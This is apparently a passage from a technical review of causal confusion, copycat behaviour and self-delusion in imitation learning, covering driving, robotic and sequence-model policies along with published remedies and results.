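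To measure the problem, they counted the failed drives in which the car had stood still with no throttle applied for at least 8 seconds before time ran out. The share of such failures grew as they added training data. In most conditions, their best policies were trained on 10 hours of demonstrations rather than 50 or 100. More hours of the same kind of driving mostly add more examples of stopped cars staying stopped.

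A car might also stall because it failed to detect that the light had changed, and counting stalls doesn't distinguish this from reliance on the speed reading. A direct test would be to overwrite the speed reading with a moderate speed while the car is stopped at a green light and see whether it pulls away.

Codevilla and colleagues instead trained the network to predict the car's speed from the image as a second task, which pushes it to pick up visual signs of how fast the car should be going, such as free space or a traffic light. In an unfamiliar town with new weather, this raised the success rate from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, though some cars still got stuck.

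A policy can avoid stalling by pressing the throttle more, but hit more cars as a result. In *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021) therefore counted both stalls and collisions. They compressed an overhead view into 128 variables and kept the two whose past values helped predict the car's future speed. Their method reduced stalls by more than 75% and collisions by more than 30% relative to earlier methods. Their selection test identifies causes only if the recorded variables include everything that influences the speed. Without that assumption, the test shows only that a variable is a good predictor, which is also true of the last action.

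### Removing only the surplus information

Wen and colleagues' remedy splits the imitator into two networks. An encoder turns the observation history into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a decoder turns the embedding into an action. A third network, the adversary, is trained to predict the previous action from the embedding, while the encoder is trained to make that prediction difficult.

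A plain adversary of this kind would remove too much information. Suppose a recording has 100 frames of waiting at a red light and 100 frames of driving after it turns green. From the second frame on, the color of the light alone is enough to guess the previous action correctly in 198 of 199 frames. An encoder that has to hide the previous action would then also have to hide the light, which the driver should be watching.

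The target-conditioned adversary therefore also receives the next action, which the imitator is supposed to predict. It can then predict that the previous action was the same and be wrong only at the switch. The color of the light doesn't improve this prediction, because it matches the next action in every frame, but information about the previous action would correct the one error. Training therefore pushes the encoder to drop the previous action but not the color of the light.

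In symbols, the encoder and decoder minimize

ℓ(decoder(e), a(t)) − α ℓ(adversary(e, a(t)), a(t−1))

where ℓ is the prediction error, a(t) is the expert's next action, a(t−1) is the previous one, and α sets how much hiding counts. The adversary is trained to make its own error small. Wen and colleagues also add an information bottleneck, which puts noise on the embedding and charges the encoder for every bit it passes on.

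On Hopper, the adversary worked as intended. A fresh network trained to recover the previous action from the embedding and the next action had an error of 0.38 × 10⁻³ for the ordinary clone and 5.97 × 10⁻³ for the clone trained against the adversary. Using the next action alone gave an error of 5.00 × 10⁻³, so the adversarially trained embedding added no measurable information about the previous action beyond what the next action already provided.

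The table below shows rewards averaged over five training runs. The third and fourth columns of figures separate the bottleneck from a plain adversary that doesn't see the next action.

| Task | One frame | Two frames | Bottleneck only | Bottleneck, plain adversary | Bottleneck, target-conditioned adversary | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1300 | 1750 | 2030 | 1629 | 2150 | 2348 |
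| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 473 | 322 | 1086 | 1780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 638 | 607 | 671 | 4963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −70 | −55 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 962 | 1310 | 1296 | 2428 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1260 | 795 | 1250 | 1336 |

The full method beat the ordinary two-frame clone on every task, although it was always less accurate at predicting held-out expert actions. De Haan and colleagues' search over masks, which also had 100 interactions with the environment, did worse on the four tasks where Wen and colleagues could run it, scoring 145 on Hopper.

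The table supports the copycat diagnosis better on some tasks than on others. The support is clearest on Hopper, where the bottleneck alone produces only a small part of the gain and the target-conditioned adversary produces most of it. On HalfCheetah the bottleneck alone does as well as the full method, and on Ant it does nearly as well, so the problem on those tasks may have been excess information in general, with the previous action as only one part of it. On five of the six tasks, two frames were better than one even without any remedy, which suggests that a policy can copy a good deal and still gain more from its memory than it loses.

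After treatment, the imitators' actions were harder to predict on all six tasks, and on Walker2d and Reacher they were harder to predict than the expert's. This is another reason to interpret the predictability test carefully, because the results on those two tasks don't show that the imitators depend less on their past than the expert does.

The adversary hasn't worked well with images. Wen and colleagues report no significant improvement from it, and when Chuang and colleagues tried it in CARLA, the resulting policy finished 58.0 of 100 drives in regular traffic, compared with 67.1 for the ordinary clone with history. Chuang and colleagues' own method instead uses a memory network, which reads the past frames and learns to predict only the change from the previous action to the next. In the red-light recording, that change is zero in every frame but one, so knowing the previous action does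 little to help the network predict it. A second network combines the memory network's features with the current frame to choose the action. This policy finished 78.1 drives in regular traffic and 52.0 in dense traffic, where the ordinary clone finished 34.1.

### Replacing the history

Testing directly whether a policy relies on its past requires changing the past inputs while keeping the current one fixed. Chuang and colleagues did this by replacing every past frame with a copy of the current frame. They used only moments when the car was moving and the policy's output on the original frames was to keep moving. A policy that merely repeats its past actions should stop when given the altered frames, because they appear to show a stationary car.

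The ordinary clone switched to stopping in 40.88% of cases. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* gives more weight to moments when the expert's action changes unexpectedly, and a clone trained this way switched in 22.96% of cases. Chuang and colleagues' policy switched in 16.18%.

These figures are much better evidence of reliance on the past than action predictability is, because the two inputs differ only in their history. They also show that the reliance is partial, since the ordinary clone drove on in 59% of cases, while a policy that only repeated its past actions would have stopped every time.

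The intervention is imperfect because repeating one frame also freezes the rest of the traffic. A car ahead that was pulling away now appears to be standing in the road, and braking for it may be sensible. The input is also unusual, since a motionless view is familiar from waiting at lights but rare on an open road. However, the other two policies received the same kind of altered input and stopped far less often, so its strangeness is unlikely to account for the whole 41%.

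The test is cleaner when the network receives the last action separately from the camera images. In *Aero-VPA*, Lee (2026) trained a simulated drone to fly through forests by cloning about 5.5 million frames of expert flight. The drone's inputs included its last velocity command, a common choice in flight control. Its median error on held-out expert frames was about 0.02 meters per second, yet it failed all 60 of its test missions.

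Lee then swapped one input at a time between pairs of frames. Swapping the last command changed the drone's output by a median of 0.85 meters per second, compared with 0.01 for the camera image or the goal, so the policy was hardly using its camera on these frames.

When the input was swapped, the network's output moved to within 0.31 meters per second of the correct action for the frame that the command came from. The correct actions for two frames typically differ by 1.13 meters per second, so the drone was closely following the wrong input. The swapped combination never appeared in training, but unfamiliarity is a poor explanation for this result because it should have made the output erratic.

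Removing the command from the input didn't solve the problem, because the policy relied instead on the drone's measured velocity, which carries almost the same information. The first successes came from DAgger, a method in which the drone flies while an expert labels the situations it reaches. The new policies succeeded on 21.1% of 180 missions, but they still copied the last command on expert frames.

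### The same history with a new destination

Zhou, Shi and Li (2025), in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, test planners by keeping the history fixed and changing the car's destination. They took 3,888 recorded traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset, each with one second of past motion, and generated other destinations that the car could reach by turning, changing lane or going straight. The resulting benchmark, Causality9k, has 9,096 scenarios. The tests run in closed loop, which means that the planner's choices determine what it sees next.

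An imitation planner reached its destination in 51% of the original scenes but in only 21% of those in Causality9k. The planner is given the map and the vehicles' past movements but not the destination. So although the low rate looks like the result of extrapolating from the past, even a planner that never copied anything would often drive to the wrong place. Zhou and colleagues partly allow for this by choosing, from the six trajectories the planner proposes at each step, the one that ends nearest the destination, which raises completion to 31%.

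Adding reinforcement learning raised it to 50%. The combined planner also receives the destination as an input, so we can't attribute the improvement to less copying alone. It got stuck in 1% of scenarios, down from 45%, but collisions rose from 16% to 22% and departures from the road rose from 9% to 27%. Causality9k is a good test of whether a planner can depart from usual behavior. Testing whether the planner's past prevents it from doing so would require changing that past as well.

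### Does a stalled car want to stand still?

As with the brake light, learned responses to cues are enough to explain all the results of swapping commands and freezing frames. The experiments provide no evidence of a mistaken causal model, such as one in which the light turns green only for cars that keep still. A policy might even represent traffic lights quite well and still give too much weight to its last action.

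A different goal, standing still, is easier to test. Suppose someone tows a stalled car up to normal speed on an open road and lets go. A policy whose goal is to stand still should brake, while a copycat should keep driving because the car has just been moving. None of these studies ran this test, but Chuang and colleagues describe two failures of the ordinary clone that come close to it. In one, the car stopped for a pedestrian and never started again. In the other, it drove through an intersection and then failed to stop behind another vehicle. Repetition explains both failures, while a preference for standing still explains only the first.

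## Robot policies with memory: causal error or missing data?

The main objection to calling these failures causal confusion is that they may not need a causal explanation. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) argue in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* that when a car keeps braking because it has just braked, the problem is ordinary distribution shift, made worse by feedback. Braking once by mistake changes the next input, which makes another mistaken braking more likely, and the car soon reaches situations that are rare or absent in the expert's recordings.

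They dispute that the previous moment is a confounder. Their definition of confounding between an observation s and an action requires P(action | s) to differ from P(action | do(s)). The brake light by itself meets this condition, since its correlation with the expert's braking disappears once a coin flip controls the light. The whole image doesn't, because when a pedestrian is in view, the expert brakes whether the light is on or off, so it makes no difference how the light was set.

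Spencer and colleagues conclude that plain cloning would recover the expert's policy if the imitator observed every relevant variable and had unlimited data covering every situation. When cloning fails, either the demonstrations are too few or the network can't represent the expert's policy exactly. The remaining prediction error is concentrated in the few situations where the convenient feature doesn't predict the right action. They concede that if there were a hidden common cause, the imitator would do badly even with unlimited data.

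Both accounts predict low error on held-out records and poor driving, so finding both doesn't show which account is right. The accounts differ more on how to fix the policy. If Spencer and colleagues are right, more varied data or a better network should fix it without anyone learning what causes the expert's actions. On the causal account, someone first has to find out which features the expert responds to, which recordings alone can't show.

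### How fast mistakes add up

Suppose a drive lasts T steps and a cloned policy errs on a fraction ε of the expert's records. Spencer and colleagues distinguish three regimes.

In the easy regime, the network can represent the expert's policy, so enough data brings ε to zero and no error remains to compound.

In the hard regime, the network can't match the expert exactly, and the imitator can reach situations that the expert never visits. After a single mistake, it may keep making errors for the rest of the drive, so total errors can grow in proportion to T²ε. Keeping the total near Tε requires further help from the expert, as in DAgger.

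In the Goldilocks regime, the network still can't match the expert, but the expert visits every situation at least occasionally. If no situation is more than C times as common for the imitator as for the expert, cloning makes at most TCε errors.

In the 100-frame drive with the brake light, C is 10. The recording has one frame with a pedestrian ahead and the light off, but a car that brakes only when the light is on meets that combination in all ten frames with a pedestrian. That car errs on 2% of the recorded frames, so it can make at most 100 × 10 × 0.02 = 20 errors on the road, and it actually makes 10.

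Spencer and colleagues address this regime by running the policy in a simulator, estimating how often it encounters each situation, and weighting the expert's records to match. In the 100-frame drive, the one frame with a pedestrian and no light would count ten times, and the frames with the light on wouldn't count at all. The brake-light rule's error would rise from 2% to 10%, so training would move the policy away from that rule, even though nobody had worked out that the light isn't a cause.

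Memory makes this harder. Suppose the same car receives two frames instead of one. From the second frame with a pedestrian onward, both frames in its input show a pedestrian with the light off. The recording contains no such pair, because the expert's light was on by the second frame. C is now infinite, and the longer input alone has moved the drive from the Goldilocks regime to the hard one.

Spencer and colleagues cloned experts on common benchmarks from 25 demonstrations each. The clone scored 3,258 on Hopper, compared with the expert's 3,554, and −107.8 on MountainCar, compared with −99.6. They also repeated experiments in which earlier papers, including de Haan and colleagues', had reported weak cloning. With stronger optimization and different networks, they got reasonable results, which suggests that some of the reported failures came from poor training. But the scores are for standard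 versions of the tasks, so they are weak evidence about inputs that display the previous action.

### Passwords and lemons

The dispute has returned in robotics because many useful tasks require memory. A robot searching drawers has to keep track of which ones it has opened, yet robots given past camera frames often do worse than those given only the current one. In *BPP*, Mark, Liang and colleagues used diffusion policies with action chunking to investigate why.

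A diffusion policy starts with random numbers and removes noise in small steps until they form actions that suit the camera images. Because it samples its actions, it can reproduce either of two good routes around an obstacle, whereas a policy trained on squared error tends to output the average of the two and hit the obstacle. With action chunking, the policy outputs several future actions at once instead of only the next one.

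Mark and colleagues designed simulated tasks that no policy can solve from the current image alone. In one, a robot has to put two lemons in a bowl and then press a button. Each lemon becomes invisible when it touches the bowl, and counting those left on the table doesn't help because the starting number varies from 6 to 10. In another task, the robot types the password 1112134 on buttons that change places in every episode. After pressing 1, it may need to press 1, 2 or 3 next, depending on how much of the password it has typed.

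Policies with a plain history of several frames performed much worse than a policy that received the true count as an input, though they did not fail outright, as earlier work had suggested they would. To see what the history policies had retained, Mark and colleagues trained a small classifier to read the number of buttons pressed so far from a policy's internal features. The classifier was accurate on new expert demonstrations. On the policy's own runs, its error was 7.2 times as high if the policy had learned to predict 10 actions at a time, and 2.9 times as high if it had learned to predict 50.

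Shorter chunks also lowered the history policy's score sharply but hardly affected the policy that received the count. Looking at the camera less often doesn't fully explain the benefit of long chunks, because a policy trained to predict 50 actions still did much better than one trained to predict 10, even when the first policy carried out only 10 actions before looking again. Perhaps a policy can predict 10 actions by continuing the present movement, but needs to know which button comes next to predict 50.

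Mark and colleagues tried to help the policy keep count by also training its image encoder to output the true number of buttons pressed. The encoder's counting accuracy improved on expert demonstrations it hadn't seen, but on the policy's own runs it fell from 86% to 18%. Guessing among the seven possible counts would give about 14%. The task score fell from 55.5% to 19.0%.

That score is the share of digits the robot gets right. A robot that pressed 1 seven times would score 57%, so a score of 55.5% doesn't by itself show any memory. The drop in counting accuracy is better evidence. Training supplied the correct count for every demonstration, but the encoder still learned to infer it from signs that are reliable only when an expert is in control. For instance, an expert's arm might approach the third button in a way that the robot's arm doesn't reproduce.

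### Histories that nobody demonstrated

Mark and colleagues blame missing coverage, meaning the demonstrations contain too few of the histories a robot can encounter. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. If a single frame could show 10 distinct situations, five frames could show 100,000 combinations. The tasks in *BPP* had between 200 and 900 demonstrations each. Skilled demonstrators also rarely fumble, so a robot that has missed the sugar bowl three times has a history unlike any demonstration, even though it only needs to try again.

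The proposed remedy, Big Picture Policies, shortens the history to a few important moments. About once a second, a vision-language model (an AI model that answers questions about images) receives the robot's latest camera image and a yes-or-no question, such as whether the gripper has just picked up a mug. The policy receives the present frame and one keyframe for each event the model detected. Three missed scoops produce no keyframes, so the policy's input is much the same as if they had never happened.

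On four tasks with real robots, the average score was 14.4% with only the current frame, 12.8% with a plain history and 53.6% with keyframes. The number of trials was small. In the drawer search, for example, keyframes raised the number of successes from 2 to 6 out of 18. When moving two handfuls of marshmallows, robots with a plain history sometimes made the dropping motion with an empty gripper, repeating the demonstrated sequence whatever the camera showed.

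This comparison doesn't isolate coverage, because keyframes also indicate which events matter. Mark and colleagues tested coverage more directly by adding demonstrations without changing the method, in a task where the robot swaps two mugs. Extra demonstrations at first made the plain-history policy worse, but with enough of them it caught up with the keyframe policy, as Spencer and colleagues' account predicts.

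More data had the opposite effect in Codevilla and colleagues' driving experiments, making stalls more common. The results probably differ because of what the extra data contained. Five people with different habits demonstrated the mug task, so more demonstrations added more kinds of history, while the extra hours of driving mostly repeated similar traffic situations. More data helps to the extent that it includes situations where the misleading cue does not predict the right action.

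### Policies that lose track of their own actions

Copying past actions can't fully explain these failures, because many recent policies depend too little on their past actions. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to predict each action from earlier ones, much as Wen and colleagues had done. They divided the network's error on the expert's actions by its error on the policy's actions. A ratio above 1 suggests copying. Their regression policies, which output a single best guess, scored above 1, as Wen and colleagues' imitators would have. But their diffusion policies scored between about 0.01 and 0.1, which means these policies' actions were far less predictable from earlier ones than the expert's were.

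They therefore trained diffusion policies to output their past actions along with the future ones, a method they call past-token prediction. The table gives success rates in percent on six simulated tasks. Short-history policies received two frames, and long-history policies usually received 16.

| Task | Diffusion, short history | Diffusion, long history | Diffusion, long history and past-token prediction | Regression, short history | Regression, long history |
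|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block | 67 | 59 | 62 | 64 | 31 |
| Fit a square on a peg | 79 | 17 | 89 | 19 | 78 |
| Hang a tool | 51 | 0 | 75 | 14 | 40 |
| Pass an object between arms | 60 | 0 | 67 | 48 | 51 |
| Return a block to its start | 28 | 20 | 98 | 43 | 100 |
| Repeat the square task | 12 | 3 | 93 | 0 | 89 |

A long history hurt the ordinary diffusion policies on all six tasks but helped the regression policies on five, even though regression policies are the ones that tend to copy. So a policy whose actions are highly predictable can still use its memory well, and a long history can hurt a policy for reasons other than copying. Low predictability may also be partly a result of failure, since a robot that has lost its grip on an object is likely to move erratically.

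In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026), Agarwal, Wei and colleagues trained nearly 200 policies to separate the effects of data, network and task. They found that the type of transformer Torne and colleagues had used often failed with long histories, even after they enlarged it. With a different network, plain long histories did much less harm, and the harm shrank with more demonstrations. On a simple lifting task, a long history did no harm.

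They also questioned why past-token prediction works. Their own policies all predicted past actions from the start, yet some still did badly with long histories. To save computing time, Torne and colleagues had also trained the image encoder on short histories and then frozen it, and part of the improvement seems to come from this step. But it doesn't always help. In *BPP*, freezing the encoder lowered the password score from 55.5% to 43.5%.

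Agarwal and colleagues then tested whether policies with long histories fail at remembering or at handling objects. In one simulated task, a block starts on the left or right, and the robot has to push it to the center, withdraw, and push it back to the side it came from. With 24 demonstrations, these policies often couldn't push the block back to either side, but when they did, they usually chose the correct one. With 48, they did well at the whole task. A version in which the robot grasps a brick instead of pushing a block needed only 12 demonstrations, probably because a slightly off-center grasp still holds, while a slightly off-center push sends the block astray.

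In a peg task with few demonstrations, longer histories lowered the error on held-out expert data but also lowered the success rate. De Haan and colleagues treat this pattern as a sign of causal confusion, but Agarwal and colleagues explain it by overfitting and distribution shift. They trained each policy only once, so the pattern could be partly noise. They also got a real robot to do the marshmallow task reliably with a plain history and 100 demonstrations. Mark and colleagues' plain-history policy had succeeded only 25% of the time with 250 demonstrations. The robots differed, but keyframes are evidently not essential for that task.

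### The white background

None of these experiments identifies the cue that a failing policy relied on. In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) set up a task where they knew which cue a policy was likely to use. A robot arm had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top. The demonstrations included both movements equally often, but most horizontal pulls took place in front of a white background. Agia and colleagues then tested the policy with the white background always in place.

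The policy succeeded in 44% of trials. It often pulled horizontally even when a book was stacked on top, and the stacked book fell. Demo-SCORE, an existing method for finding bad demonstrations, trains a classifier to tell the robot's failed runs from its successful ones. It attributed the failures to the stacked book, which is associated with failure because a horizontal pull does no damage without one. Such a comparison could not have singled out the background, which was white in every run.

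Agia and colleagues' method instead traces the robot's actions to the demonstrations that made them more likely. For each action in a run, it estimates how the action's probability would change if one demonstration counted slightly more in training. A demonstration's score rises if it made the actions in successful runs more likely and falls if it did so for actions in failed runs. The estimate uses the network's gradients, so it doesn't require retraining the policy for each demonstration.

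The demonstrations with the worst scores were horizontal pulls in front of a white background. Removing them made the remaining data more balanced, and a policy trained on those data succeeded in 21 of 25 trials (84%), up from 11 of 25. This is good evidence that the link between white backgrounds and horizontal pulls caused the failures, although changing the background in front of the trained robot would have tested its reliance on white more directly.

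Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran that more direct kind of test in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*. They trained a robot policy that follows written instructions on two groups of simulated tasks, filming one group only from the left and the other only from the right. Then they swapped the camera positions. The policy never completed the task in its instructions. It scored 0.73 out of 1 on their measure of how often it carried out a task from the group filmed from that camera position in training. Disruption from an unfamiliar picture would not explain why the policy performed the other group's tasks so competently.

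### One failure described at two levels

Missing coverage and causal confusion mostly describe the same failure at two levels. Gaps in the training data explain why training could not rule out a bad rule, and causal confusion is a property of the rule the policy learned. *Workspace Models* (2026) combines the two in this way, treating causal confusion and copycat behavior as forms of overfitting to long histories.

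The level matters for predicting what a policy will do. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the data did not pair the left-hand tasks with the right-hand camera. That gap is enough reason to expect trouble, but the policy might still have followed its instructions, flailed, or done the other group's tasks. Only the cue it relied on explains why it so often did the other group's tasks. Of the four explanations of failure, a gap in coverage is compatible with both unfamiliar input and learned responses to cues. Changing one feature at a time helps tell them apart.

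Repairing a policy doesn't require knowing which cues are causes. Agia and colleagues' method identified the harmful demonstrations without any information about the background, and Spencer and colleagues' weighting would steer training away from the brake-light rule without identifying the light as an effect. For repair, the objection to the causal diagnosis is largely right, provided that the data contain at least a few examples in which the cue predicts the wrong action.

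Some distribution shifts involve no misleading cue. In another of Agia and colleagues' tasks, a robot tucked a bin into place, usually by sliding it. The researchers then changed the weight distribution inside the bin, which the robot couldn't see, and sliding became unreliable. Because most of the demonstrations had used sliding, the policy kept doing it and failed every time.

More data of the same kind can't fix some causal failures. In Agarwal and colleagues' grasping task, policies that saw only 4 or 8 frames did badly at every amount of data tested. The expert's next move depends on whether the brick is on its way out or on its way back, and a few frames of a gripper holding a brick look the same in both cases. The stage of the task therefore influences both what the robot sees and what the expert does, but is hidden from the policy. This is the hidden common cause that Spencer and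 colleagues allow as an exception. A policy that sees a longer history can identify the stage, but it needs demonstrations that cover many more histories.

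## Sequence models that treat their own actions as evidence

A long enough history can sometimes reveal what the expert knew, but it also contains the policy's own actions. Each action in the expert's records gives some information about what the expert knew when choosing it, but an action the policy chose without that knowledge gives none. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows that a model trained only to continue expert records treats both kinds of action as evidence of what the expert knew. The paper calls the resulting errors self-delusions.

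Sequence models take a series of past actions and observations and output probabilities for what comes next. Language models are the best-known example. To turn a sequence model into an agent, engineers sample an action from its prediction of the expert's next action, carry it out, add it to the history and repeat.

### The prize and the frog

One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. The records show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

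In 1,000 recorded games, the expert opens each box about 500 times and finds the prize every time. A sequence model trained on these records correctly predicts that the expert will open box 1 with probability ½, and that the expert will find the prize in whichever box they open.

Now the model plays. It draws an action at random and opens box 1. Let θ be the number of the box with the prize. If the model treats its action as an ordinary observation, Bayes' rule gives

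P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

where 1 and 0 are the expert's probabilities of opening box 1 when the prize is in box 1 and in box 2. The model is now certain of a prize. If it had drawn box 2, it would have been just as certain about box 2.

If the action is an intervention, it doesn't depend on θ. The model opens box 1 with probability ½ wherever the prize is, so

P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = ½

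and the probability of a prize is also ½. If the model plays 1,000 games, it will open box 1 about 500 times and find a frog in about 250 of them.

The calculations differ in the factor P(a | θ), the probability of the action given the prize's location. Conditioning uses the expert's probability, which differs between the two locations. Under an intervention, the factor is the same for both locations, so it cancels out.

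If the model's observations show where the prize is, the two calculations give the same result. With the prize visibly in box 1, both predict a frog in box 2, because the action adds no information about θ. The results are nearly the same if the observations almost determine θ, so Ortega and colleagues expect self-delusion to do little harm in many practical domains.

The records alone don't determine which calculation is right. Suppose a stagehand waits for the player to choose and then puts the prize in the chosen box. The records would look the same, but a prize would be certain after any choice. As Ortega and colleagues point out, working out the effect of an intervention requires knowing the causal structure, which here means knowing whether the prize is placed before or after the choice.

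### How a failure can raise confidence

Opening the box ends the delusion in the box game, but the delusion can last much longer when feedback is noisy, as in Ortega and colleagues' second example, a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The imitator doesn't know which arm is best.

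Suppose it pulls arm 3, which had a 20% chance of being the best, and wins nothing. If it conditions on the pull, arm 3 gets a weight of 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 and each of the other four arms gets 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075, so the probability that arm 3 is best rises to 0.15 / 0.45, or 33%. If it treats the pull as an intervention, the factors 0.6 and 0.1 are removed and the probability falls to 0.25 / 3.25, or 8%.

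When the model conditions on its own actions, a pull of arm 3 counts six to one in favor of that arm, and a failure counts only three to one against it. Each further failure on arm 3 therefore doubles that arm's odds relative to each other arm.

Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds for each method. With conditioning, one run pulled arm 3 in 19 rounds although it paid out only 5 times, another mostly pulled a different wrong arm, and the third found the best one. With interventions, all three runs pulled the best arm almost every time in the last five rounds.

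Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, ran a similar game for 2,000 steps while varying the expert's error rate and the noise in the feedback. With some settings, the conditioning learner matched the expert. With slightly different settings, it never switched from its random first choice, which was right in one episode out of five. The learner that treated its actions as interventions matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information. The sudden change in the conditioning learner's results fits the arithmetic above, because its success depends on whether the feedback outweighs the false evidence from its own pulls. A less reliable expert helps this learner, because each pull is then weaker evidence.

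This failure comes from a hidden common cause, the exception that Spencer and colleagues allow, although the behavior looks like that of a copycat policy. Both groups computed their learners' choices directly from the known probabilities, so neither gaps in the data nor trouble fitting it can explain the failure.

### Training on the model's own histories

Ortega and colleagues propose a solution in which the model acts during training while an expert who knows θ watches. The model learns from observations in the usual way, which they call factual teaching. It predicts what the environment will return, and the loss is −log of the probability it gave to the actual observation.

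Counterfactual teaching trains the model to choose actions. The model assigns a probability to each action and samples one, and the expert then reveals what she would have done at that point. The penalty is −log of the probability that the model gave to the expert's action. The model's own action stays in the history, and the expert's action is used only to compute the penalty.

To see why this works, suppose that players of the box game have to name a box twice before anyone opens one. In the expert's records the second choice always repeats the first, so a cloned model learns to repeat its own first choice with probability 1. Under counterfactual teaching, the model names box 1 at random in about 500 of 1,000 training games. The prize is in box 2 in about half of those games, so the expert's second choice is box 2 about 250 times, and the model learns to give box 2 a probability of ½ after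 naming box 1. Ortega and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible model trained this way learns the interventional probabilities.

The procedure resembles DAgger, but DAgger is meant to cover situations missing from the expert's records, so it matters less as the learner's predictions improve. When information is hidden from the learner, the correction is necessary even if the learner predicts the expert perfectly.

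It also needs an expert to be available. Ortega and colleagues leave learning from recordings alone as an open problem. Once the model's action differs from the recorded one, the rest of that recording no longer applies. Another recording that starts with the model's action may come from a game with the prize in the other box, and collecting more recordings doesn't change this.

Sometimes the learner can infer the hidden information. *Causal confounds in sequential decision making* (Swamy, 2022) gives the example of a car whose sensors miss a stop sign. If the cars around it all slow down, the policy could infer after a few moments that it should slow down too. This is plausible because the sign stays the same throughout the episode and affects what the car observes, so a longer history provides more evidence of it.

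A policy trained only on the expert's histories may still fail to use that evidence, because it treats its own early guesses as the expert's actions. Swamy and colleagues prove that training on the learner's own histories avoids this problem, provided that the history eventually identifies the hidden context and that early mistakes are recoverable. In the long run, such a learner's average performance matches or nearly matches the expert's. The result doesn't cover mistakes that can't be undone, such as driving into the junction. Training this way doesn't require querying the expert, since methods like GAIL also use the learner's own histories. In simulated control tasks, access to history worsened the performance of learners trained only on expert records, but it helped those trained on their own histories to identify the context.

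*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) proves that repeatedly retraining a model on its own games and their results can also remove self-delusion. The paper describes a related error about the model's *future* actions. In its card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, an opening heart wins half the time whatever comes next, and every other sequence loses.

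Suppose a model learns from players who choose at random, then imitates the winners. In eight average games, one player wins with three diamonds and two win after an opening heart, so the model opens with a heart two-thirds of the time. Opening with a heart is a mistake, because after an opening diamond the model would always play two more and win. The model makes this mistake because its prediction reflects what random players do after a diamond. Each round of retraining on the model's own winning games doubles the odds of an opening diamond, raising its probability from 1/3 to 1/2, 2/3, 4/5 and so on toward 1.

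### Learning from one's own choices

In data from games the model played itself, opening box 1 yields a prize about half the time, and P(prize | a = 1) and P(prize | do(a = 1)) are both ½. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) develops this point into a general argument about agents that learn by acting in their environment.

Such an agent chooses its actions on the basis of what it observes now and what it has inferred from earlier observations. It therefore has access to everything that causes its actions, apart from random exploration, which has no connection with the reward. No hidden variable can then influence both the action and the reward. If a probability already conditions on all the causes of an action, cutting the arrows from those causes changes nothing, so

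P(reward | observation, action) = P(reward | observation, do(action)).

Schulte and Poupart illustrate this with a hockey player who is fit half the time and shoots only when she is fit and close to the goal. Her shot goes in only if she is fit and the goalkeeper isn't, and the goalkeeper is also fit half the time. A coach who can't tell whether she is fit sees half of her shots go in. If he orders her to shoot from close range whether or not she is fit, she scores only a quarter of the time, because she is unfit half the time. The player knows whether she is fit. When she is fit and close, her chance of scoring is ½ whether she chose to shoot or was ordered to.

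The argument holds only if she uses that knowledge. If she kept a log of her shots and goals but not of her fitness, she would reach the same wrong answer as the coach. A reinforcement learner could make a similar mistake if its critic ignored an input that influenced its actor.

There is also an exception for agents that don't know why they act. Schulte and Poupart discuss the computer scientist Elias Bareinboim's example of a gambler who doesn't realize that drink is influencing his bets. His inclination to make a risky bet is evidence that he is drunk and should reconsider. They consider such hidden influences unlikely in a computer program, because its interface defines its inputs.

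The result removes the confusion between an action's correlation with reward and its effect on reward. It does not cover the effects of changing other features of the situation, such as a coin that always appeared beside the same wall in training. It also leaves the brake-light problem unsolved, because that problem concerns what an expert would do if someone changed the light.

Conditional probabilities are also not enough for reasoning in hindsight. Suppose the hockey player is fit and close to the goal, but passes, gets the puck back and scores. The goalkeeper must have been unfit, so if the player had shot instead of passing, she would certainly have scored. The ordinary conditional probability of scoring with that earlier shot is only ½.

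### Learning to experiment from recordings

*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model trained only on recordings can learn to find out what causes what, if the recordings include experiments.

Each episode of the main task has a new causal graph over five variables, A to E. The agent has five steps in which to set variables and observe what changes. It then receives a cue naming the variable to maximize. The agent learns by behavioral cloning from an expert that sets each variable in turn, works out the graph from the results, and chooses the best intervention.

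D did not influence E, even indirectly, in any of the 1,277 graph structures in the training data. In the tests, the main influence on E always ran through D, yet the agent still earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices also matched the expert's significantly better than four simpler rules did, such as repeating the experiment that had given the highest value or choosing the variable most correlated with the target. An agent that had only memorized which variables tend to affect E would have had no reason to choose D.

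Agents performed much worse when they could only watch the variables during the test instead of experimenting by setting them. They also generalized less well when trained on only 428 graph structures, and did poorly with 195.

This evidence doesn't contradict Ortega and colleagues, because the expert in these recordings has no private knowledge. It experiments in an order that doesn't depend on the graph, and its final choice uses results that the imitator can also see. Conditioning on an action therefore gives the same predictions as intervening on it. Because a record of someone else's experiment still contains interventions, the result does count against Judea Pearl's broader claim, quoted by Lampinen and colleagues, that systems trained on observed data can't get beyond associations.

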